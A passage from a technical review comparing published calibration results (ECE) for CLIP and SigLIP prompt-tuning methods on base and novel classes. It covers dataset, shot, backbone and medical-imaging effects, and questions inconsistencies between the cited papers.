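For all three learners, the penalty reduced the error on novel classes and increased it on base classes. This is good evidence for a trade-off, since each comparison is between versions of the same learner. CoOp's error fell by 10 points on novel classes and rose by less than 3 on base classes. But for MaPLe and CoPrompt, the error rose slightly more on base classes than it fell on novel ones, so the penalty is worthwhile for them only if novel classes matter more to the user.

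The trade-off is less convincing as a rule about all prompt learners. The next table adds six learners to the original seven. The first four results come from Wang and colleagues (2025), and the last two from Ahamed and colleagues (2026), who average over ten datasets, leaving out ImageNet. Zero-shot CLIP's base and novel ECEs are 3.58% and 4.61% in the 2025 paper, and 3.79% and 4.65% in the 2026 paper.

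| Learner | Base ECE (%) | Novel ECE (%) | Datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DePT (Decoupled Prompt Tuning) | 6.04 | 14.58 | 11 |
| CoPrompt | 2.56 | 5.96 | 11 |
| TCP (class-aware prompts) | 4.71 | 4.07 | 11 |
| PromptKD (prompts learned by distillation) | 4.73 | 4.38 | 11 |
| HiCroPL (linked text and image prompts) | 3.81 | 3.69 | 10 |
| MMRL (a shared space for text and images) | 2.66 | 3.72 | 10 |

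TCP and PromptKD fit the trade-off because, like KgCoOp, they are worse than zero-shot CLIP on base classes and slightly better on novel ones. DePT doesn't fit, because it is much worse on both. Its novel average happens to be the same as CoOp's in that paper, 14.58%, but the results on individual datasets differ. CoPrompt also fits poorly with the explanation behind the trade-off. Its constraint towards the original CLIP should make it resemble KgCoOp, but its errors look more like MaPLe's.

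MMRL and HiCroPL are the strongest evidence that a prompt learner need not worsen calibration on either base or novel classes. MMRL has a lower ECE than zero-shot CLIP on both, while HiCroPL matches zero-shot CLIP on base classes and has a lower ECE on novel ones. Each has a lower novel-class ECE than zero-shot CLIP on eight of the ten datasets.

Tuning also affects confidence quite differently in MMRL than in KgCoOp. MMRL's average accuracy on base classes is 86.4%, compared with 69.2% for zero-shot CLIP. Given their ECEs, MMRL's mean confidence on these classes must be at least 83.7% and zero-shot CLIP's at most 73.0%. Tuning therefore raised confidence on base classes by more than ten points, enough to keep up with accuracy, without a matching increase in error on the novel classes. These figures come from a single paper, so replication by another group would be useful.

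PromptSRC had already come close to this result in the 2024 measurements, where it was within 0.2 points of zero-shot CLIP on base classes and 0.6 points better on novel ones. The trade-off therefore describes well the difference between CoOp and KgCoOp and the effect of strengthening KgCoOp's penalty, but other designs can largely avoid it.

### Agreement between the papers

The four papers come from only two groups. Wang and colleagues based their 2025 experiments on the code from 2024. The paper by Ahamed and colleagues shares an author with the one by Sharifdeen and colleagues and reuses most of its results for the older learners. The evidence therefore consists of two main sets of experiments and one repetition.

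Sharifdeen and colleagues leave ImageNet out of their results for four learners. To make the papers comparable, the table below excludes it for every paper, with averages recalculated over the other ten datasets. The column headings give each paper's year, and 2026 is the paper by Sharifdeen and colleagues.

| Model | Base ECE, 2024 (%) | Base ECE, 2025 (%) | Base ECE, 2026 (%) | Novel ECE, 2024 (%) | Novel ECE, 2025 (%) | Novel ECE, 2026 (%) |
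|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 3.8 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 4.7 | 4.9 | 4.7 |
| CoOp | 3.1 | 3.2 | 6.8 | 14.2 | 15.0 | 12.6 |
| CoCoOp | 3.8 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 6.8 | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| MaPLe | 2.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 6.1 | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| KgCoOp | 6.2 | 6.1 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| ProDA | 5.1 | – | 4.0 | 4.5 | – | 9.0 |
| ProGrad | 6.1 | – | 5.2 | 4.5 | – | 4.5 |
| PromptSRC | 3.9 | 3.9 | 4.3 | 4.1 | 4.4 | 4.6 |

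Most of the results agree to within about a percentage point. In all three papers, CoOp has by far the highest novel ECE, CoCoOp and MaPLe are moderately above zero-shot CLIP, and KgCoOp is close to or below it. The small difference for zero-shot CLIP comes entirely from DTD, where the 2025 paper gives a novel ECE of 8.89% instead of 6.86%. A different handwritten prompt or a copying mistake could explain this, but chance variation between runs could not, because zero-shot CLIP involves no tuning.

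Published results for base classes differ most on CoOp's ECE, with averages of 2.95%, 3.07%, 6.35% and 6.82%. The last two come from the same results, since 6.82% is Sharifdeen and colleagues' 6.35% average recalculated without ImageNet. FGVCAircraft accounts for more than half of the increase in the average since 2024. Published values for CoOp's base ECE on that dataset were 5.56% in 2024 and 5.84% in 2025, but Sharifdeen and colleagues report 25.70%.

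They treat this error as underconfidence, which is hard to believe. CoOp's accuracy on these classes is 35.23% in their table, so pure underconfidence would require a mean confidence of about 9.5%. Zero-shot CLIP's mean confidence on the same classes is at least 24.7%, and cross-entropy training normally raises confidence. Pure overconfidence would require a mean confidence of about 61%, which is much more plausible for a model that has overfitted its tuning images.

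The results on the other datasets are similar. In all three papers, CoOp's three highest base ECEs are on FGVCAircraft, DTD and SUN397. The temperature experiment suggested that CoOp was overconfident on base classes for four datasets, including these three. Much of the 6.35% average is therefore probably overconfidence, which makes it poor evidence for dual miscalibration.

Different training settings might explain why the error is so much larger in the 2026 results. Sharifdeen and colleagues give a learning rate of 0.005 and a batch size of 8, whereas the earlier papers used 0.002 and 32 for CoOp. The smaller batch size results in four times as many updates per pass through the images, and the higher learning rate makes each update larger. However, their supplement also says that they followed each method's recommended settings, so it isn't clear which settings produced the CoOp results.

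### Signs of mixed runs

The 2026 tables by Sharifdeen and colleagues also appear to combine results from different tuning runs. The clearest sign is that CoOp's accuracy changes after temperature scaling. Scaling doesn't reorder the logits, so accuracy should stay the same. Instead, average base accuracy rises from 81.00% to 83.06%, and base accuracy on FGVCAircraft rises from 35.23% to 42.00%. Average accuracy on novel classes falls from 68.32% to 66.92%.

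The scaled and unscaled results must therefore come from different runs, unless the tables contain errors. The scaled run's base accuracy of 83.06% is also closer to the figures reported for CoOp elsewhere, which were 82.69% in the CoCoOp paper and 82.97% in the 2025 calibration paper. This suggests that the unscaled run, which had the base ECE of 6.35%, was the unusual one.

CoOp's ECE is identical in the 2024 and 2026 papers on ImageNet's base classes (1.65%), ImageNet's novel classes (10.69%) and SUN397's novel classes (13.70%). The 2025 paper has 1.38%, 10.40% and 15.98% for the same three. New tuning runs are very unlikely to reproduce three averages to two decimal places. CoOp's results on most of the other datasets differ between the 2024 and 2026 papers, so its 2026 average probably mixes old and new runs.

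The supplement has a related problem with ACE, a version of ECE whose bins hold equal numbers of predictions. For CoOp on DTD's novel classes, Sharifdeen and colleagues report an ACE of 26.88% in the supplement but an ECE of 20.82% in the main paper, though the two metrics usually agree closely. The 2024 paper's ECE for the same case was 26.86%. On Flowers102, the ACE is 18.33% and the ECE is 12.13%, while the 2024 ECE was 18.34%. The ACE results therefore seem to come from the 2024 runs or very similar ones.

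Two further repetitions affect the comparison of corrections:

- The results for DAC, the correction that Wang's group proposed in 2024, are the same as in the original paper on all 11 datasets for CoOp. The 2026 table therefore compares DAC on the old CoOp runs with a new correction on other runs.
- For KgCoOp with a correction called ZS-Norm, the base-class table repeats the novel-class accuracy and ECE on ten of the 11 datasets. At least one of the two sets of results must be wrong.

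This casts little doubt on CoOp's overconfidence on novel classes, which the 2024 and 2025 papers found without relying on the 2026 results. The earlier figures of about 3% for CoOp's ECE on base classes are more credible than 6.35%.

ProDA's calibration on novel classes is less certain because the two measurements of it disagree. Over the ten datasets, its ECE was 4.5% in the 2024 paper, slightly below zero-shot CLIP's, and 9.0% in the earlier 2026 paper, higher than any other learner's except CoOp's. The largest increases were on EuroSAT, from 4.84% to 21.85%, and SUN397, from 1.49% to 14.08%. Ahamed and colleagues also list 9.0%, but they took the figure from the earlier 2026 paper rather than measuring it again. Anyone who wants to use ProDA on novel classes should measure its calibration directly.

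## Variation with dataset, number of shots and backbone

CoOp's ECE on novel classes is under 2% on pictures of pets but over 28% on pictures of aircraft, so an average over 11 datasets is a poor guide to any one of them. The number of labelled images and the pretrained backbone also affect ECE, though less is known about their effects.

### Results by dataset

The table gives the novel-class ECEs that Wang and colleagues measured in 2024, in order of CoOp's error.

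| Dataset | Content | Zero-shot CLIP (%) | CoOp (%) | CoCoOp (%) | MaPLe (%) | KgCoOp (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGVCAircraft | aircraft models | 6.55 | 28.44 | 11.26 | 10.38 | 12.53 |
| DTD | textures | 6.86 | 26.86 | 15.71 | 15.71 | 7.03 |
| UCF101 | human actions | 5.52 | 19.24 | 4.48 | 2.38 | 2.64 |
| Flowers102 | flower species | 4.91 | 18.34 | 11.49 | 13.43 | 5.99 |
| SUN397 | scenes | 3.48 | 13.70 | 2.20 | 3.01 | 1.28 |
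| EuroSAT | satellite images | 9.12 | 12.71 | 12.32 | 9.06 | 6.82 |
| StanfordCars | car models | 3.31 | 12.50 | 2.31 | 2.02 | 2.81 |
| ImageNet | objects and animals | 2.09 | 10.69 | 1.65 | 2.39 | 1.80 |
| Caltech101 | objects | 1.60 | 4.08 | 3.89 | 1.33 | 1.96 |
| Food101 | dishes | 1.83 | 3.83 | 1.70 | 1.26 | 1.98 |
| OxfordPets | cat and dog breeds | 3.42 | 1.83 | 2.19 | 2.51 | 3.16 |

CoOp's ECE is above 10% on eight of the 11 datasets. The increase in ECE over zero-shot CLIP is largest on FGVCAircraft (22 points) and DTD (20 points), followed by UCF101 and Flowers102 (between 13 and 14 points each). The increase is less than 4 points on EuroSAT.

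CoCoOp and MaPLe have their highest errors on DTD, Flowers102, FGVCAircraft and EuroSAT. The first three account for practically all of the harm from tuning. On the other eight datasets, the average ECE is 3.8% for zero-shot CLIP, 3.8% for CoCoOp and 3.0% for MaPLe. (The identical 15.71% for both learners on DTD could be a copying slip. Sharifdeen and colleagues list 11.26% for CoCoOp and 12.16% for MaPLe, which are still well above zero-shot CLIP.)

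KgCoOp's ECE is almost twice zero-shot CLIP's on FGVCAircraft, but at most about one point above it on every other dataset. ProGrad and PromptSRC, which also keep the tuned model close to the original, have ECEs of 13.18% and 9.79% on FGVCAircraft, so this constraint doesn't seem to be enough to prevent miscalibration there. The later measurements by Sharifdeen and colleagues partly agree, with ECEs of 9.21% for ProGrad and 12.92% for PromptSRC, but only 6.06% for KgCoOp. They also list KgCoOp's accuracy as 36.77% on both the base and novel halves of FGVCAircraft, so that row may contain an error.

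OxfordPets is the only dataset on which CoOp has a lower ECE than zero-shot CLIP. The reason is probably zero-shot CLIP's calibration on that dataset, rather than a difference in how CoOp's confidence behaves. Zero-shot CLIP gets about 97% of the novel pets right, so it can hardly be overconfident, and its ECE of 3.42% must include some underconfidence. A method that raises confidence on every dataset would therefore improve calibration on OxfordPets and worsen it on the others.

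The temperature scaling experiment fits this explanation. For KgCoOp, the temperature fitted on base classes appears to raise confidence, as discussed in the previous section. Scaling with it raised KgCoOp's ECE on novel classes for ten datasets but lowered it from 3.16% to 1.36% on OxfordPets.

### What the worst datasets have in common

DTD and OxfordPets are similar in size. DTD has 23 novel classes and 384 tuning images, and OxfordPets has 18 and 304. CoOp uses the same settings on both, yet its ECE is nearly 15 times as high on DTD. Neither the number of classes nor the amount of tuning data can explain a difference that large.

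CLIP's accuracy before tuning may better explain the differences between datasets. Zero-shot CLIP is least accurate on FGVCAircraft and DTD, where CoOp's ECE is highest, and most accurate on OxfordPets, Caltech101 and Food101, where CoOp's ECE is lowest. Over the ten datasets other than ImageNet, the rank correlation between zero-shot accuracy and CoOp's ECE is about −0.76.

This correlation arises partly because high accuracy limits how overconfident a model can be. A model that classifies 96% of images correctly can't be overconfident by more than 4 points. The correlation also depends on the datasets with the highest and lowest zero-shot accuracy. It is reversed among the five datasets where zero-shot accuracy is between 60% and 80%, leaving out DTD. Among these, CoOp's ECE is lowest on StanfordCars and EuroSAT and highest on Flowers102 and UCF101, where zero-shot CLIP is most accurate.

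Several other explanations fit some of the datasets:

- **Classes that look alike.** Aircraft models and flower species are hard to tell apart, but so are dog breeds, and many dishes look similar too.
- **Unusual class names.** CLIP's training captions probably contained few careful uses of "MD-87" or "pitted". This might explain FGVCAircraft and DTD, but hardly UCF101, whose classes are everyday actions and sports.
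- **Unusual images.** Close-ups of textures and satellite images differ from typical web photos. UCF101 and SUN397 mostly show ordinary scenes, though, and CoOp's ECE is higher on both of them than on EuroSAT.
- **Distance from the base classes.** A dataset's novel classes may differ more or less from the classes used in tuning, which a later section takes up class by class.

Eleven datasets are too few to separate the effects of low zero-shot accuracy, classes that look alike and unusual class names. FGVCAircraft, for example, has all three. It would help to keep the same images and change only one other thing, such as by replacing each aircraft's model number with a short description, or by randomly dividing the classes into base and novel halves several times.

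Overconfidence on novel classes seems to depend on the tuning method as well as the dataset. Wang and colleagues also tested FLYP, a 2023 method that updates all the weights of both encoders. Its average novel ECE is 13.27%, close to CoOp's 13.84%, so the overconfidence may not be specific to learned prompts. FLYP's ECE is higher than CoOp's on FGVCAircraft (36.52%), SUN397 (21.72%) and StanfordCars (19.90%), and slightly higher on Flowers102 (20.58%). But on DTD it is 12.30%, less than half of CoOp's. FGVCAircraft and Flowers102 therefore seem to be difficult for both kinds of tuning, while much of the error on DTD comes from CoOp itself.

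Sharifdeen and colleagues and Ahamed and colleagues also tested MaPLe on four variants of ImageNet, which include sketches and artistic renditions. Its ECE was between 2.5% and 4% on all four. The figures for base and novel classes are almost the same throughout, and on two of the variants they are identical to two decimal places. Two different sets of classes are unlikely to give such similar results, so the tables probably show essentially the same test twice and are no evidence about novel classes.

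### Confidence levels on DTD

The table gives the signed gaps, in percentage points, that Wang and colleagues report for DTD's novel classes at each confidence level. A gap of exactly zero most likely means the bin was empty.

| Confidence | CoOp | MaPLe | ProGrad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10–20% | +19.24 | 0.00 | −3.82 |
| 20–30% | +18.86 | −12.80 | +0.14 |
| 30–40% | +15.87 | +3.90 | −0.10 |
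| 40–50% | +20.42 | +16.73 | +4.29 |
| 50–60% | +33.28 | +10.50 | +6.31 |
| 60–70% | +30.30 | +38.07 | +3.48 |
| 70–80% | +37.84 | +23.93 | +8.11 |
| 80–90% | +41.60 | +19.11 | +1.23 |
| 90–100% | +18.57 | +12.13 | +4.86 |

CoOp's gap between confidence and accuracy is largest, at 41.6 points, in the 80–90% confidence bin. Taking each bin's midpoint as its mean confidence gives CoOp an estimated accuracy of about 35% at 60–70% confidence, 37% at 70–80% and 43% at 80–90%. Accuracy then rises sharply to about 76% at 90–100%.

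CoOp's confidence on DTD is too high, and between 60% and 90% it also barely distinguishes right predictions from wrong ones. Labels with 85% confidence are only a few percentage points more accurate than labels with 65%. Labels in the top confidence bin are much more accurate, although about a quarter of them are still wrong.

The table doesn't give the number of images per bin, but the ECE allows a rough estimate. CoOp's ECE on DTD is 26.86%, while the top bin's gap is 18.57 points. Since no bin has a gap above 41.6 points, at least 36% of the images must lie outside the top bin, assuming the ECE and the gaps come from the same runs. The large gaps in the middle of the table therefore affect a substantial share of the predictions. The lowest non-empty bin, however, may well contain only one or two images, because its gap of 19.24 points is only possible if practically all its predictions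 are wrong and have confidence just under 20%.

ProGrad's largest gap is 8 points, and its gap at 80–90% confidence is only 1.2 points. It trains the same kind of context vectors as CoOp on the same images, so prompts can be tuned on DTD without severe overconfidence. MaPLe falls between CoOp and ProGrad. Its largest gap, at 60–70% confidence, is larger than CoOp's, but the gap shrinks at higher confidence.

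### Number of shots

All the results so far come from tuning with 16 images per base class. Wang and colleagues also varied this number and found miscalibration on novel classes at every setting. They contrast this with accuracy, which tends to improve with more shots.

Ahamed and colleagues (2026) report a more specific trend. They tuned CoOp, CoCoOp and MaPLe with 4, 8, 16 and 32 images per class. ECE was higher with fewer shots on base classes, but increased at the higher shot counts on novel classes. Both papers plot these results without listing the values, so it is hard to say how strong the trend is or whether it holds on each dataset.

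If the trend is right, labelling more images of the base classes won't fix overconfidence on the novel ones and may make it worse. It would also make the problem harder to notice, because someone who goes from 4 to 32 images per class and checks the model on base classes would see both accuracy and calibration improve.

The reason for the trend is less clear, because more shots can also mean more training. On DTD's 24 base classes, 4 shots give 96 images. With CoOp's batch size of 32, that is 3 updates per pass, or 600 over 200 passes. With 32 shots, the same number of passes takes 4,800 updates. The higher novel ECE could therefore come from the extra updates rather than the extra images. Varying the number of images while keeping the number of updates fixed would separate the two effects.

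### Training length

The learners make very different numbers of passes through the tuning images. Their batch sizes also differ, so more passes don't always mean more updates. The table shows the number of updates and the total number of images processed on DTD, counting repeats, calculated from the settings that Wang and colleagues list.

| Learner | Passes | Batch size | Updates on DTD | Images processed on DTD | Novel ECE on DTD (%) |
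|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoOp | 200 | 32 | 2,400 | 76,800 | 26.86 |
| KgCoOp | 200 | 32 | 2,400 | 76,800 | 7.03 |
| ProDA | 100 | 4 | 9,600 | 38,400 | 8.22 |
| ProGrad | 100 | 32 | 1,200 | 38,400 | 4.22 |
| PromptSRC | 50 | 4 | 4,800 | 19,200 | 5.79 |
| CoCoOp | 10 | 1 | 3,840 | 3,840 | 15.71 |
| MaPLe | 5 | 4 | 480 | 1,920 | 15.71 |

CoOp processes 40 times as many images as MaPLe and 20 times as many as CoCoOp, which could well contribute to its higher ECE. But CoCoOp makes more updates than CoOp, at the same learning rate, so training length is a plausible reason for the difference between those two only if it is measured in images.

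Training length alone doesn't determine calibration. KgCoOp trains for as long as CoOp, but its ECE on DTD is close to zero-shot CLIP's. MaPLe makes only 480 updates, yet its ECE is more than twice zero-shot CLIP's. I suspect length matters most for learners without a constraint, because nothing stops their text embeddings from moving further as training continues.

The learners differ in other settings too. CoOp and KgCoOp use 16 context vectors, CoCoOp uses 4 and MaPLe uses 2. Wang and colleagues list a prompt depth of 0 for MaPLe, whereas its original design adds vectors to the first nine layers. If they ran MaPLe at that depth, their results for it may not apply to the standard version.

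Wang et al., Sharifdeen et al. and Ahamed et al. don't report how a learner's calibration changes during training. It would take little compute to save CoOp's context vectors every ten passes and measure the signed gap on base and novel classes each time. If the gap on novel classes kept growing after accuracy on base classes had levelled off, stopping training earlier would be an easy improvement.

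### Other versions of CLIP

The backbone is the pretrained model that the prompts are added to. The results above come from CLIP with the image encoder ViT-B/16, a transformer that divides the image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels. ViT-B/32 uses larger patches, so it captures less detail. ResNet-50 is an older, convolutional design.

Wang and colleagues compared the three on Flowers102. The table shows ECE on novel classes.

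| Image encoder | CoOp (%) | CoCoOp (%) | ProGrad (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15.72 | 6.00 | 4.10 |
| ViT-B/32 | 21.07 | 9.71 | 5.11 |
| ViT-B/16 | 18.34 | 11.49 | 5.45 |

The order of the learners is the same with every encoder, and ResNet-50 gives the lowest ECE for each learner. Sharifdeen and colleagues also tested CoOp with all three encoders, and on Flowers102 they found the same order of encoders as Wang and colleagues, with an ECE of 10.24% for ResNet-50, 12.13% for ViT-B/16 and 13.28% for ViT-B/32. Each value is about a third lower than Wang and colleagues'.

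Flowers102 isn't typical, however. The next table gives CoOp's novel ECE on ten datasets, with CLIP results from Sharifdeen and colleagues and SigLIP results from Ahamed and colleagues.

| Dataset | CoOp, ResNet-50 (%) | CoOp, ViT-B/32 (%) | CoOp, ViT-B/16 (%) | SigLIP, zero-shot (%) | CoOp, SigLIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGVCAircraft | 18.75 | 16.75 | 30.44 | 12.00 | 17.82 |
| DTD | 25.47 | 19.74 | 20.82 | 3.10 | 13.28 |
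| UCF101 | 13.47 | 10.32 | 18.74 | 2.76 | 3.77 |
| SUN397 | 9.07 | 8.57 | 13.70 | 2.78 | 3.82 |
| Flowers102 | 10.24 | 13.28 | 12.13 | 3.98 | 8.48 |
| EuroSAT | 22.18 | 17.18 | 11.88 | 4.11 | 16.90 |
| StanfordCars | 8.08 | 8.53 | 11.73 | 0.69 | 1.93 |
| Food101 | 0.86 | 1.33 | 3.03 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Caltech101 | 3.57 | 3.29 | 2.16 | 0.83 | 1.14 |
| OxfordPets | 2.10 | 2.30 | 1.67 | 0.97 | 1.24 |
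| Average | 11.38 | 10.13 | 12.63 | 3.22 | 6.94 |

CoOp's average novel ECE is above 10% with each version of CLIP, so the problem isn't limited to ViT-B/16. The average also shows no clear trend from weaker to stronger encoders. ViT-B/16's average is 1.25 points higher than ResNet-50's, but nearly all of that difference comes from FGVCAircraft. Without that dataset, the averages are 10.6% for ResNet-50, 9.4% for ViT-B/32 and 10.7% for ViT-B/16.

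Neither paper gives zero-shot results for ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32, so we can't tell how much of their error comes from tuning. This matters most for EuroSAT, where ResNet-50's ECE is almost twice ViT-B/16's. Zero-shot CLIP with ResNet-50 may already do badly on that dataset.

Ahamed and colleagues report an average of 9.38% for ResNet-50 on the same ten datasets. Their individual results match Sharifdeen and colleagues' except on DTD, where they list 5.47% instead of 25.47%. The most likely explanation is a missing digit, since the other two encoders have ECEs of around 20% on DTD, so Sharifdeen and colleagues' average of 11.38% is more credible.

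### SigLIP

SigLIP is a 2023 model that, like CLIP, compares images with text. It is trained to classify each image-caption pair separately as matching or not, while CLIP is trained by comparing each image with a whole batch of captions at once. Ahamed and colleagues used the ViT-B/16 version, so the image encoders are comparable in size.

CoOp's average ECE on novel classes is 6.94% with SigLIP, about half of its 12.63% with CLIP. But zero-shot SigLIP averages 3.22%, so tuning still more than doubles the ECE. Nearly 90% of the increase comes from EuroSAT, DTD, FGVCAircraft and Flowers102, the same four datasets that account for most of CoCoOp's and MaPLe's ECE with CLIP.

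On the novel classes of StanfordCars, CoOp has an ECE of about 12% with CLIP and 1.93% with SigLIP, although the photos and class names are the same. Zero-shot accuracy on these classes is 75% with CLIP and 96% with SigLIP. The calibration error therefore depends on what the model learned about the classes before tuning, and neither their names nor their similarity is enough to make it large.

The EuroSAT results don't fully fit that explanation. Zero-shot SigLIP is slightly more accurate than CLIP on the dataset's novel classes and much better calibrated, with an ECE of 4.11% against 9.12%. But after tuning with CoOp, SigLIP's ECE rises to 16.90%, 5 points higher than CLIP's.

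The other learners rank much as they do on CLIP. On SigLIP, average novel ECE is 5.57% for CoCoOp, 4.66% for MaPLe and 3.48% for KgCoOp. Of the nine learners that Ahamed and colleagues tested, only HiCroPL (2.77%) has a lower average than zero-shot SigLIP. These averages probably overstate SigLIP's vulnerability, because EuroSAT's five novel classes again have a large effect on them. Without EuroSAT, KgCoOp, ProGrad, MMRL and HiCroPL all have a lower average than zero-shot SigLIP's 3.1%, while CoCoOp is at 4.0% and CoOp at 5.8%.

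CoOp is probably overconfident on SigLIP, as it is on CLIP, but only signed gaps between confidence and accuracy could confirm this.

### Medical images

Researchers often warn about overconfidence in medical imaging, but there is little evidence on novel classes there. Sharifdeen and colleagues tested prompt tuning on PLIP and QuiltNet, two models trained on microscope images of tissue and their descriptions. The table gives their results for tuning with plain cross-entropy on three tissue datasets.

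| Dataset | PLIP accuracy (%) | PLIP ECE (%) | QuiltNet accuracy (%) | QuiltNet ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KatherColon | 83.91 | 5.92 | 87.97 | 2.49 |
| DigestPath | 82.87 | 9.50 | 81.59 | 11.27 |
| PanNuke | 66.70 | 17.82 | 69.82 | 19.70 |

The errors are large on two of the three datasets, but the paper gives neither zero-shot results nor signed gaps for this experiment. It also doesn't mention a split into base and novel classes, so the models may have been tested on the same classes they were tuned on. CoOp's ECE on base classes averages only about 3% on the usual 11 datasets. If the tuning and test classes were the same, an ECE of 18% to 20% on PanNuke would mean that one can't count on such good calibration in medical work, even for classes with labelled images.

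Some of the same researchers have since produced MVC-Bench (2026), a calibration benchmark for medical vision-language models. For a hospital that expects new diagnoses, the relevant test is still one that separates base and novel classes and uses the hospital's own kind of images.

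## Separating lost accuracy from excess confidence

A tuned model can become overconfident on novel classes because its confidence rises, its accuracy falls, or both. ECE doesn't show which happened. The difference matters because lowering the model's confidence can undo the first change but can't restore lost accuracy.

### Dividing up the change

The signed gap is mean confidence minus accuracy, so any change in it splits exactly into two parts:

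$$\Delta\mathrm{gap} = \Delta\overline{\mathrm{conf}} - \Delta\mathrm{acc}$$

Each Δ is the tuned model's value minus zero-shot CLIP's, for the same images and list of labels. Suppose zero-shot CLIP gets 74 of 100 novel images right with a mean confidence of 74%. One tuned model keeps the same mean confidence but gets only 62 right. Another still gets 74 right, but its mean confidence is 86%. Both have a signed gap of +12 points, the first entirely from lost accuracy and the second entirely from excess confidence.

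This split is arithmetic and doesn't identify causes. A single shift in the text embeddings can change both which label scores highest and by how much, so the lost accuracy and the excess confidence may have the same cause.

When a paper gives only accuracy and ECE, these still limit how far confidence can have moved, because the signed gap is never larger in size than the ECE. If zero-shot CLIP has an ECE of *E₀* and the tuned model has *E₁*, then

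$$\Delta\mathrm{acc} - (E_0 + E_1) \;\le\; \Delta\overline{\mathrm{conf}} \;\le\; \Delta\mathrm{acc} + (E_0 + E_1)$$

The same limits hold for plain averages over datasets. They are often wide, and one extra column with mean confidence would make them unnecessary.

### Why base accuracy is the wrong reference

The difference between a tuned model's base accuracy and its novel accuracy is a misleading measure of the damage done by tuning. The table shows why, using average accuracies over 11 datasets that Wang and colleagues published in 2025.

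| Model | Base accuracy (%) | Novel accuracy (%) | Base minus novel | Novel accuracy relative to zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 69.49 | 74.32 | −4.83 | – |
| CoOp | 82.97 | 61.74 | +21.23 | −12.58 |
| DePT | 83.70 | 65.04 | +18.66 | −9.28 |
| KgCoOp | 82.29 | 72.21 | +10.08 | −2.11 |
| CoCoOp | 80.57 | 72.47 | +8.10 | −1.85 |
| CoPrompt | 82.32 | 73.29 | +9.03 | −1.03 |
| MaPLe | 82.11 | 73.89 | +8.22 | −0.43 |
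| PromptKD | 85.74 | 79.80 | +5.94 | +5.48 |

CoOp's accuracy is 21 points lower on novel classes than on base classes, but tuning lowered its accuracy on the novel ones by only 12.6 points. The rest of the gap comes from the 13.5 points it gained on base classes, minus the 4.8-point lead that the novel classes had before tuning. PromptKD shows most clearly that this gap doesn't measure the accuracy lost in tuning. It is almost 6 points less accurate on novel classes than on base classes, yet tuning made it 5.5 points more accurate on the novel ones.

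The difference in zero-shot accuracy between base and novel classes also varies by dataset, so no single adjustment would correct the shortcut. Sharifdeen and colleagues list accuracies of 63.6% on the base classes of StanfordCars and 75.0% on its novel classes. On Caltech101, accuracy is higher on the base classes, at 97.2% compared with 94.1% on the novel classes.

### CoOp on novel classes

CoOp's average ECE on novel classes is 14.58% in the 2025 paper, and zero-shot CLIP's is 4.61%. The limits that follow don't appear in the paper, but can be calculated from its averages:

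- CoOp's mean confidence is at most 61.74 + 14.58 = 76.3%.
- Zero-shot CLIP's mean confidence is at least 74.32 − 4.61 = 69.7%.
- Tuning therefore raised mean confidence by at most 6.6 points, while accuracy fell by 12.6.

The rise could reach 6.6 points only if zero-shot CLIP were underconfident and CoOp overconfident on every dataset. If zero-shot CLIP's signed gap averaged zero, the rise would be at most 2.0 points. Lost accuracy thus accounts for at least two-thirds of the growth in CoOp's signed gap.

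This is hard to reconcile with the explanation from Wang and colleagues, which relies on "nearly unchanged accuracy on new classes". That description fits MaPLe, CoPrompt and CoCoOp, which lose less than two points. For CoOp, it leaves out the loss of accuracy, which seems to be the larger part of the problem.

Some of the rise in confidence is real, since a plot of mean confidence on UCF101 shows an increase on both halves after tuning. But CoOp also loses a lot of accuracy on UCF101. In the results of Sharifdeen and colleagues, its accuracy on novel classes falls from 78.6% to 62.8%, while confidence rises by at most 8.5 points.

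The two 2026 papers understate the loss of accuracy on novel classes too. Sharifdeen and colleagues write that CoOp and MaPLe improve on zero-shot CLIP's accuracy on these classes, but in their own table CoOp is 6 points less accurate. Ahamed and colleagues write that prompt tuning improves zero-shot accuracy, but their nine learners average 74.1% on novel classes, compared with 74.9% for zero-shot CLIP.

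The share of CoOp's overconfidence that comes from lost accuracy depends on whose runs are used. The next table repeats the calculation for novel-class results from the 2025 paper, Sharifdeen and colleagues, and Ahamed and colleagues. The results from Ahamed and colleagues leave out ImageNet.

| Results for CoOp | Zero-shot accuracy (%) | CoOp accuracy (%) | Accuracy lost | Largest possible rise in confidence | Smallest share due to accuracy |
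|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, 2025 | 74.32 | 61.74 | 12.6 | 6.6 | 66% |
| CLIP, 2026 | 74.30 | 68.32 | 6.0 | 10.9 | 35% |
| SigLIP, 2026 | 81.67 | 76.16 | 5.5 | 4.7 | 54% |

In the 2026 results for CLIP, lost accuracy and excess confidence could be about equal. Those results probably combine several tuning runs, so I give the 2025 figures more weight. Still, CoOp's accuracy on new classes varies so much between papers that anyone who tunes a model should measure both parts directly on that model.

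The balance between lost accuracy and excess confidence also differs between datasets. The table below uses the 2026 results for CLIP and assumes that all of CoOp's ECE is overconfidence. It gives ranges because it is unknown whether zero-shot CLIP is itself overconfident or underconfident.

| Dataset | Zero-shot accuracy (%) | CoOp accuracy (%) | Accuracy lost | Implied change in confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
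| UCF101 | 78.60 | 62.83 | 15.8 | −2.6 to +8.5 |
| FGVCAircraft | 35.90 | 24.79 | 11.1 | +12.8 to +25.9 |
| StanfordCars | 75.00 | 65.29 | 9.7 | −1.3 to +5.3 |
| DTD | 60.60 | 52.98 | 7.6 | +6.3 to +20.1 |
| Flowers102 | 77.50 | 69.90 | 7.6 | −0.4 to +9.4 |

On UCF101 and StanfordCars, lost accuracy contributes more than excess confidence throughout the range. On FGVCAircraft, and probably on DTD, excess confidence contributes more. CoOp's ECE is highest on FGVCAircraft and DTD, so the worst cases seem to require both lost accuracy and excess confidence. If some of CoOp's bins are underconfident, its confidence rose by less than the table implies.

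### An extreme case in medical images

One medical experiment does separate base and novel classes. Wang and colleagues tuned CLIP on five of the nine tissue types in PathMNIST and treated the other four as novel. The results on those four were as follows.

| Model | Novel accuracy (%) | Novel ECE (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 44.71 | 15.27 |
| CoOp | 31.58 | 61.28 |
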